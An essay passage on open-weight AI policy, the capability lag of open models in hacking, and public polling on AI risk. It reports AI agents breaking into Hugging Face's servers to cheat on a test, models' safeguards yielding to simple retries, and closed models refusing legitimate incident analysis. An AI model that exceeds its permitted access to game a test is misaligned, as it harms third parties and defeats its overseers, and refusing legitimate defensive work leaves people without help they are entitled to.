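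OpenAI could warn Washington about Chinese models and still sign a letter in favour of American ones. The letter asks governments not to restrict open weights but doesn't commit any company to releasing them, so OpenAI gave up very little by signing. Not signing also suited the interests of Anthropic, which sells access to closed models. Both sides had money at stake, which is a reason to check their claims but doesn't settle who is right.

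In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI argued that companies should not open-source dangerous capabilities, because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, but a hospital can't replace its systems that quickly. Papadatos thought Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, was overstating the case when he argued that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions more.

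These arguments are about different defenders. A large technology company can install a new defence almost immediately, but many hospitals run old equipment and have few security staff. A hospital with the same open model as the company may still have no one to operate it.

American rules did not settle the dispute. According to The Next Web, the White House had a voluntary framework for checking the hacking abilities of certain closed models, but it reportedly did not yet cover open ones. TechRadar read the letter as an attempt to get ahead of a possible clampdown, but noted that nobody knew what the next rules would be.

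### How far behind the open models are

The 2015 plan depended on many people having AIs of similar strength. Researchers can now measure how close the world is to this using the open-weight lag, which is how far in time the best open model trails earlier closed models of similar ability.

Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6 on an index of many tests published by the research group Epoch AI. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the average lag of open models since January at four months, or 8 points. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, an improvement that took OpenAI more than eight months, so the gap looks wider in points than in months. The scores are also imprecise. Kimi K2.6's plausible range, 148 to 159, includes GPT-5.5's score.

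Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measured only hacking ability. In July 2026 AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open models lagged closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The leading open model was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. It matched closed models from four months earlier on 70 short tasks and one from almost seven months earlier on longer simulated attacks, though AISI considered the second result weaker evidence because there were fewer tests.

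Safeguards hardly affected the results. DeepSeek's model refused some tasks but usually complied when the testers tried again. One long simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed models used for comparison, but $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's model, both of which are open.

Like Alexander, AISI saw the lag as time for defenders to prepare. In April 2026 two closed models had shown some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever measured. With a lag of 4 to 7 months, open models would match them between August and November, but AISI warned that it could not tell from its results whether this would happen.

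Kimi K3 had not caught up with the best American models by July. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it on a simulated attack on a company network. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2 (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). But in one of ten attempts Kimi K3 finished the whole attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, and its safeguards did not stop it. The simulated network had no defenders, so a real one would be harder to attack.

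In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings, put the lag in hacking ability at 6 to 7 months. This is longer than most of AISI's range, but Epoch used different tests, so it doesn't show that the gap had widened. The same list reports that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. Researchers did this rather than criminals, but the result makes it harder to maintain the 2024 judgement that open models add little hacking risk.

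These figures give some support to both sides. With a lag of a few months, the public can download models not far behind the best, so open releases do spread power. But a safeguard on a closed model may then protect people for only a few months. The lag is longer for people who want to run a model on their own equipment. In 2025 Epoch found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within about a year.

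### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, and the company used AI to investigate. Many people took this as evidence for the letter's claim that defenders need open models. By Hugging Face's own account, an open Chinese model played a smaller part than it does in many reports, which say the model contained the attack after a closed model's safeguards got in the way.

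Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) says that a monitoring system that uses language models to pick out suspicious activity alerted the company to the intrusion. The disclosure doesn't name the models. Staff then had to work out what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first sent the material to leading closed models through paid services, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

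The company then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers. With the model's help, staff finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days, without sending stolen passwords or other sensitive data outside the company. To contain the attack, Hugging Face closed the security hole, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. Hugging Face credits GLM-5.2 with the analysis but not with these measures.

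At that point Hugging Face did not know who was responsible. OpenAI later said that its models had broken in during a test of their hacking ability, looking for information that would let them cheat. It also said that by the time the two companies made contact, Hugging Face's security team and agents had stopped the activity and begun containment and analysis with open-source models. OpenAI's account therefore gave open models a somewhat larger role than Hugging Face's did. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a newsletter article, identified the closed models that blocked the analysis as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

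The incident exposed a weakness in the 2024 assessment of marginal risk, which assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. The attacker could use its abilities freely, while the defenders' best tools refused to help. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) stressed that Hugging Face turned to a Chinese model only after trying others. If the United States had banned such models without providing an alternative, the investigation would probably have taken longer.

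Hugging Face said the incident was "not an argument against safety measures" on closed models. It advised other companies to set up a capable model on their own computers before they need one. The advice is sensible, though Hugging Face's business depends on open models and it signed the letter eight days later. AI companies could also solve much of the problem by verifying security teams and giving them versions with fewer restrictions. But a company investigating an attack by its supplier's own AI might not want to ask that supplier for help.

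The case is encouraging but limited evidence that AIs can restrain other AIs. GLM-5.2 was useful even though CAISI found it was well behind the strongest American models at hacking. Reading a log may be easier than carrying out the attack it records, so a defender's AI may not have to be as capable as the attacker's. That helps the argument for open models, which are usually weaker than closed ones.

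However, the defenders' AI did not prevent the attack. The agents moved through several of Hugging Face's systems over a weekend and reached some internal data and credentials. They were trying to cheat on a test, and they left a detailed record for investigators. A more capable AI that was trying to avoid detection might not leave one. Hugging Face also has specialists and powerful computers, and one reader commenting on its report asked whether a small company without them could have done the same.

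This also differed from the situation Altman described in 2015, in which good people's AIs contain Dr. Evil's, because no criminal was directing the agents. The company that owned them noticed the strange activity itself and could shut them off because they were running on its own computers. If an attacker had been using a downloaded open model, no company could have shut it off.

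## What surveys show about how the wider public reasons

Unlike Joy, Musk and Alexander, most people never argue about AI in public, so pollsters have to ask for their views. In 2016 the British Science Association found that 36% of the British public believed AI threatened humanity's long-term survival, according to Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016). Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll released on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

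The fear may have grown, but these figures can't show by how much, because the countries and the questions differ. People can also be concerned about a disaster without expecting one, just as they insure their houses against fires they don't expect.

### Two early surveys

In June 2018 the polling company YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults for Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, Russell's co-author on the reply to Etzioni. The questionnaire, printed in *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), asked each person whether they agreed that AI, robots, or both "require careful management", with each person seeing one of the three versions. Overall, 82% agreed. Such a mild statement is hard to reject, since people could say the same about aircraft or medicines.

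Zhang and Dafoe also found that 41% supported developing AI and 22% opposed it. Before answering, people read five examples of what AI already did, such as translating languages and predicting who was at risk of disease. These examples may have raised support, because they are useful and nothing like a superintelligence. When asked about machines that could do almost all economically important work better than a typical person, 34% expected harm and 26% expected benefit. Twelve percent chose the most pessimistic answer, which mentioned possible human extinction.

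In *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal asked 1,078 people in the United Kingdom about eight predictions, four meant as hopes and four as fears. Respondents rated how they felt about each prediction from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited), and how likely they thought it was on a similar scale. The table gives the share who chose one of the three lowest or three highest scores for five of the predictions.

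| What AI might do | Concerned | Excited | Likely | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make daily life easier by doing more tasks for us | 13% | 29% | 48% | 5% |
| Strengthen our military with smarter weapons | 34% | 17% | 42% | 7% |
| Make us over-reliant on machines and replace people in jobs, relationships and socialising | 51% | 8% | 35% | 12% |
| Enable computers to become more powerful than us | 45% | 7% | 30% | 16% |
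| Become the perfect friend, ready to meet our every desire | 30% | 11% | 18% | 26% |

The researchers intended the predictions of smarter weapons and a perfect friend as hopes, but more people found them worrying than exciting. Like Hawking's warning to the BBC, the prediction about powerful computers leaves out a step, because machines could become more powerful than people without harming them. The prediction about jobs also mentions relationships, which Cave and colleagues admitted was an oversight, so nobody can tell which of the two people feared for.

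Before showing people these predictions, the researchers asked those who had heard of AI how they would describe it to a friend. A quarter of the 622 answers mentioned robots. Only 14 mentioned fiction, and two of those named *The Terminator*. This gives little support to the common idea that the public gets its fears from films, although people may not know where their fears come from. The question didn't ask about feelings, but 7.7% expressed anxiety. One person feared that "we might lose control of our lives if AI takes over". Another 36 wrote little more than "scary" or "creepy".

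A worry stated like this is not an argument, because it leaves out what the AI would do, why, and what could prevent it. The person may have had reasons and not bothered to type them. Experts can be just as brief in written survey answers. In the 2025 survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, one AI expert's whole answer about misconceptions was that "the current approach does not lead to general AI at all!"

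People gave fuller reasons for feeling powerless. About 62% of the British respondents disagreed that they could influence how AI develops. When the researchers asked why, some said that nobody would ask them, or that they lacked the technical knowledge. Others thought companies would go ahead whatever individuals wanted, and one wrote that "our governments are too weak to reel in the maniacs creating Artificial Intelligence". This second group raised the same objection that Kurzweil and More made to Joy's plan, that nobody could make everyone stop.

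### What people fear now

Quinnipiac University asked Americans which worried them more, people using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. Misuse came first, by 52% to 33%, even though the poll followed months of news about agents breaking into other companies' computers. But people who chose misuse may also fear loss of control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

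Few people in these polls trusted the companies. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 27% of Americans told Gallup (2026) that they trusted businesses some or a lot to use AI responsibly. This distrust is related to the fear of concentrated power but isn't the same, because a person can distrust a company for selling a shoddy product without expecting it to dominate everyone else.

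Some pollsters name specific dangers in their questions. In *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), a survey for the American campaign group Demand Progress, 63% of respondents thought that AI could be dangerous in the next few years, "for instance" by developing biological or nuclear weapons or blackmailing users. This shows that people find such dangers believable once someone suggests them, but not that they would have thought of them unprompted.

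Researchers need open questions to learn how the public reasons. When the Pew Research Center asked Americans in 2025 why they rated AI's risks to society as high, the most common kind of answer was that AI would weaken human skills and relationships. OpenAI's founders and their critics hardly discussed this fear of dependence. A respondent to a University of Maryland survey described a political form of misuse, arguing that deliberately misleading videos would be "the downfall of any democratic society".

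Interviews can show how people connect ideas. After a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, reporters spoke to some participants, and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quoted some of them. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, imagined self-driving trucks running day and night on the motorway he uses, and feared for his job. He mentioned *The Terminator*, but only as something people relate to, and said he didn't know how AI would turn out. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, rejected the argument that the United States must develop AI because China is doing it. She thought Americans could be more humane than that. She objected to an AI race on moral grounds, while Bostrom and his colleagues had worked out the extra risk from such a race. Journalists choose whom to quote, so two interviews can't show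 how common either line of thought is.

Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* (2026) describes a way to get longer answers from more people. The firm asked 1,087 American adults to speak into a microphone, then transcribed and sorted what they said. Speaking takes less effort than typing, but analysts still have to choose a category for each answer, and a rambling answer may fit several.

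### What people want done

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly. In October 2026 the Los Angeles Times reported that 64% thought it was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. Around the start of June, 65% told YouGov (2026) that it was advancing too quickly. When Quinnipiac University offered four choices about its pace, 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

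Support for regulation is also strong. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down. In Britain, two-thirds wanted close regulation even if it slowed companies down, according to ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI*. Support in the United States differs surprisingly little by party. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation, even though Republicans had overtaken Democrats since late 2024 in their confidence in AI to act in the public interest.

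*Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported that eight in ten voters in a Fox News poll favoured a careful approach, but there was little agreement on who should regulate AI. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute (2025), Americans preferred international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientists to AI companies for this role.

In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems, about as many as supported safety standards. The question did not test whether they would still want one after hearing why such a switch is hard to guarantee. The institute campaigns for more caution about AI, so its choice of questions deserves some scrutiny, although it publishes its full results.

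### How the question changes the answer

In the same survey, support for a ban depended heavily on the alternative. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between banning systems more powerful than today's and having no regulation, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. When the choice was between a ban and mandatory safety standards, 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the standards.

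If the same people answered both questions, at least 42% of them (63 − 21) chose the ban the first time but not the second. Their answers could be consistent, since someone who likes standards best, a ban next and no rules least would answer this way. A campaigner for the ban could truthfully report that 63% of voters prefer it, and an opponent that 21% do, but neither figure means much without the alternative voters were offered.

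The format of a question also affects the answers. In the same survey, 82% of voters agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that they can control it. This is close to a conditional ban, but voters only had to agree or disagree. People tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements, so pollsters often get lower figures when they offer alternatives. The Future of Life Institute found that just under two-thirds of Americans supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. A year later, when Quinnipiac University also offered a slowdown as an option, only 30% said they wanted companies to stop.

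Answers also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 70% of American voters agreed with the 2023 one-sentence statement on extinction in July of that year, but only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did in 2024. The surveys used identical wording but took place at different times.

Differences between age groups are less clear. The AI Policy Institute found that 73% of voters aged 65 or over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. But the Los Angeles Times reported more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60. The pollsters asked different questions, and only one poll was limited to likely voters, so the results don't establish that either generation is more worried.

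### What the public thinks about open models

In September 2023, YouGov polled 1,118 American voters about open-source AI for the AI Policy Institute. The institute's *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models* reported that 47% opposed open-sourcing powerful models and 23% supported it. The remaining 30% did neither. The institute suspected that most people had never heard of model weights, so it simplified the question, which made it somewhat less precise.

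That was a sensible decision, but it makes the result hard to interpret. In June 2024, TIME reported on another of the institute's polls, which suggested that voters were broadly sceptical of open-source AI. The magazine described the issue as whether companies should be allowed to release their models' source code. Someone who imagines a company publishing its code may not realise that releasing the weights gives the public a working model. People also give opinions on things they know nothing about. In an American study from the late 1970s, about a third of respondents offered a view on the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which did not exist.

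There seems to be no well-known poll on open weights from 2025 or 2026, so it is hard to say whether DeepSeek's success, or the use of an open model to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, changed many people's minds.

The public's other answers show fear of misuse, which is a reason to oppose open models, but also distrust of the companies, which is a reason to want them. Pollsters could probably get a majority on either side by mentioning only criminals or only monopolies. To ask fairly, they would need to mention both and describe how capable the model is, since even many supporters of open weights would hesitate to release a model that could help someone make a new disease.

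### Which arguments change minds

In 2024 AI Impacts, the forecasting group that had summarised Etzioni's survey, tested arguments on the public. Its write-up, *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, describes four polls of about 570 Americans in total, 500 of them in the main poll. Each person estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or leave humanity substantially disempowered, then read one argument, rated how compelling it was, and estimated the probability again.

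Ten of the arguments were real. They ranged from the standard one in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, that people will build highly competent agents with goals that conflict with human welfare, to a simple appeal to expert opinion. The eleventh, a control, was presented as an explanation of how AI might threaten humanity, but was only an argument that AI might contribute substantially to music production.

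In the main poll, 65% of people kept the same estimate, 20% (about 100 people) raised it and 15% (about 75) lowered it. If the arguments had been equally likely to raise or lower an estimate, a difference at least this large would still have arisen by chance about one time in 15. On average, estimates rose by only about 1.3%.

The arguments that raised estimates most were about familiar human activities getting out of control. One was that people with much more power might choose futures that others would consider catastrophic. Another was that AI might help people invent other dangerous technologies, and a third was that events might move too fast for anyone to manage. Arguments about AI as a hostile agent or a second intelligent species came next. This fits the Quinnipiac result, in which people worried more about other people than about machines.

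The appeal to expert opinion did worst, although campaigners have relied on it heavily since 2023. One reader of the results suggested that this was because the argument gave 5% as an example of the risk that experts saw, while participants' own estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%. Someone who began at 24% and trusted the experts should have lowered their estimate.

The ranking is uncertain because, if the arguments were spread evenly, only about 45 people read each one. In a group that size, a finding that 20% raised their estimates has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. The control argument did third worst at raising estimates but was rated third most compelling, ahead of most of the real arguments, which shows how noisy the answers were. AI Impacts itself called the work "small and scrappy".

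In the first poll, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 didn't change them. In later rounds without the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. An argument that convinces people on its own may therefore convince them less in a real debate, where they usually hear the reply too. People also gave much lower estimates when they chose from buttons, which included "less than 1%" and "1–5%", than when they typed a number or moved a slider, so the average of 24% depends partly on the answer format. The reader who explained the expert result also doubted the numbers, saying that the world would look quite different if a typical person really expected a one in nine chance of extinction.

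### Does talk of extinction distract from other harms?

The 2023 *Nature* editorial that Price criticised complained that talk of doomsday draws attention away from the harm AI does today, such as biased decisions and fake sexual images. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether such talk has this effect on individuals, using three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in all. Participants in the first and third experiments were American, and half of those in the second were British.

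Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in style. In the first experiment, people then rated what AI was capable of causing. In the second, they rated how likely various outcomes were and how serious they would be. In the third, they gave all three ratings.

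Reading about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. It did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who read about extinction rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference just missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. In the third and largest experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

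The third experiment's result could be due to chance. It doesn't prove that there was no effect, but it limits how large the effect is likely to be. The published figures imply a 95% range from a drop of about 0.18 points to a rise of about 0.40, so a drop as large as the one in the second experiment is unlikely, at least among similar Americans reading similar headlines. In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

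The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and balanced them only for ideology and gender. The participants read the headlines once and answered in the same session. Years of repeated coverage might have a different effect.

The ratings also let people worry about everything at once, but politicians and funders have to divide limited time and money. A committee that spends an hour on superintelligence can't spend that hour on biased hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, says the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, regulation and political agendas. To find out, researchers would have to track how funding and committee time are divided, which opinion surveys don't measure.
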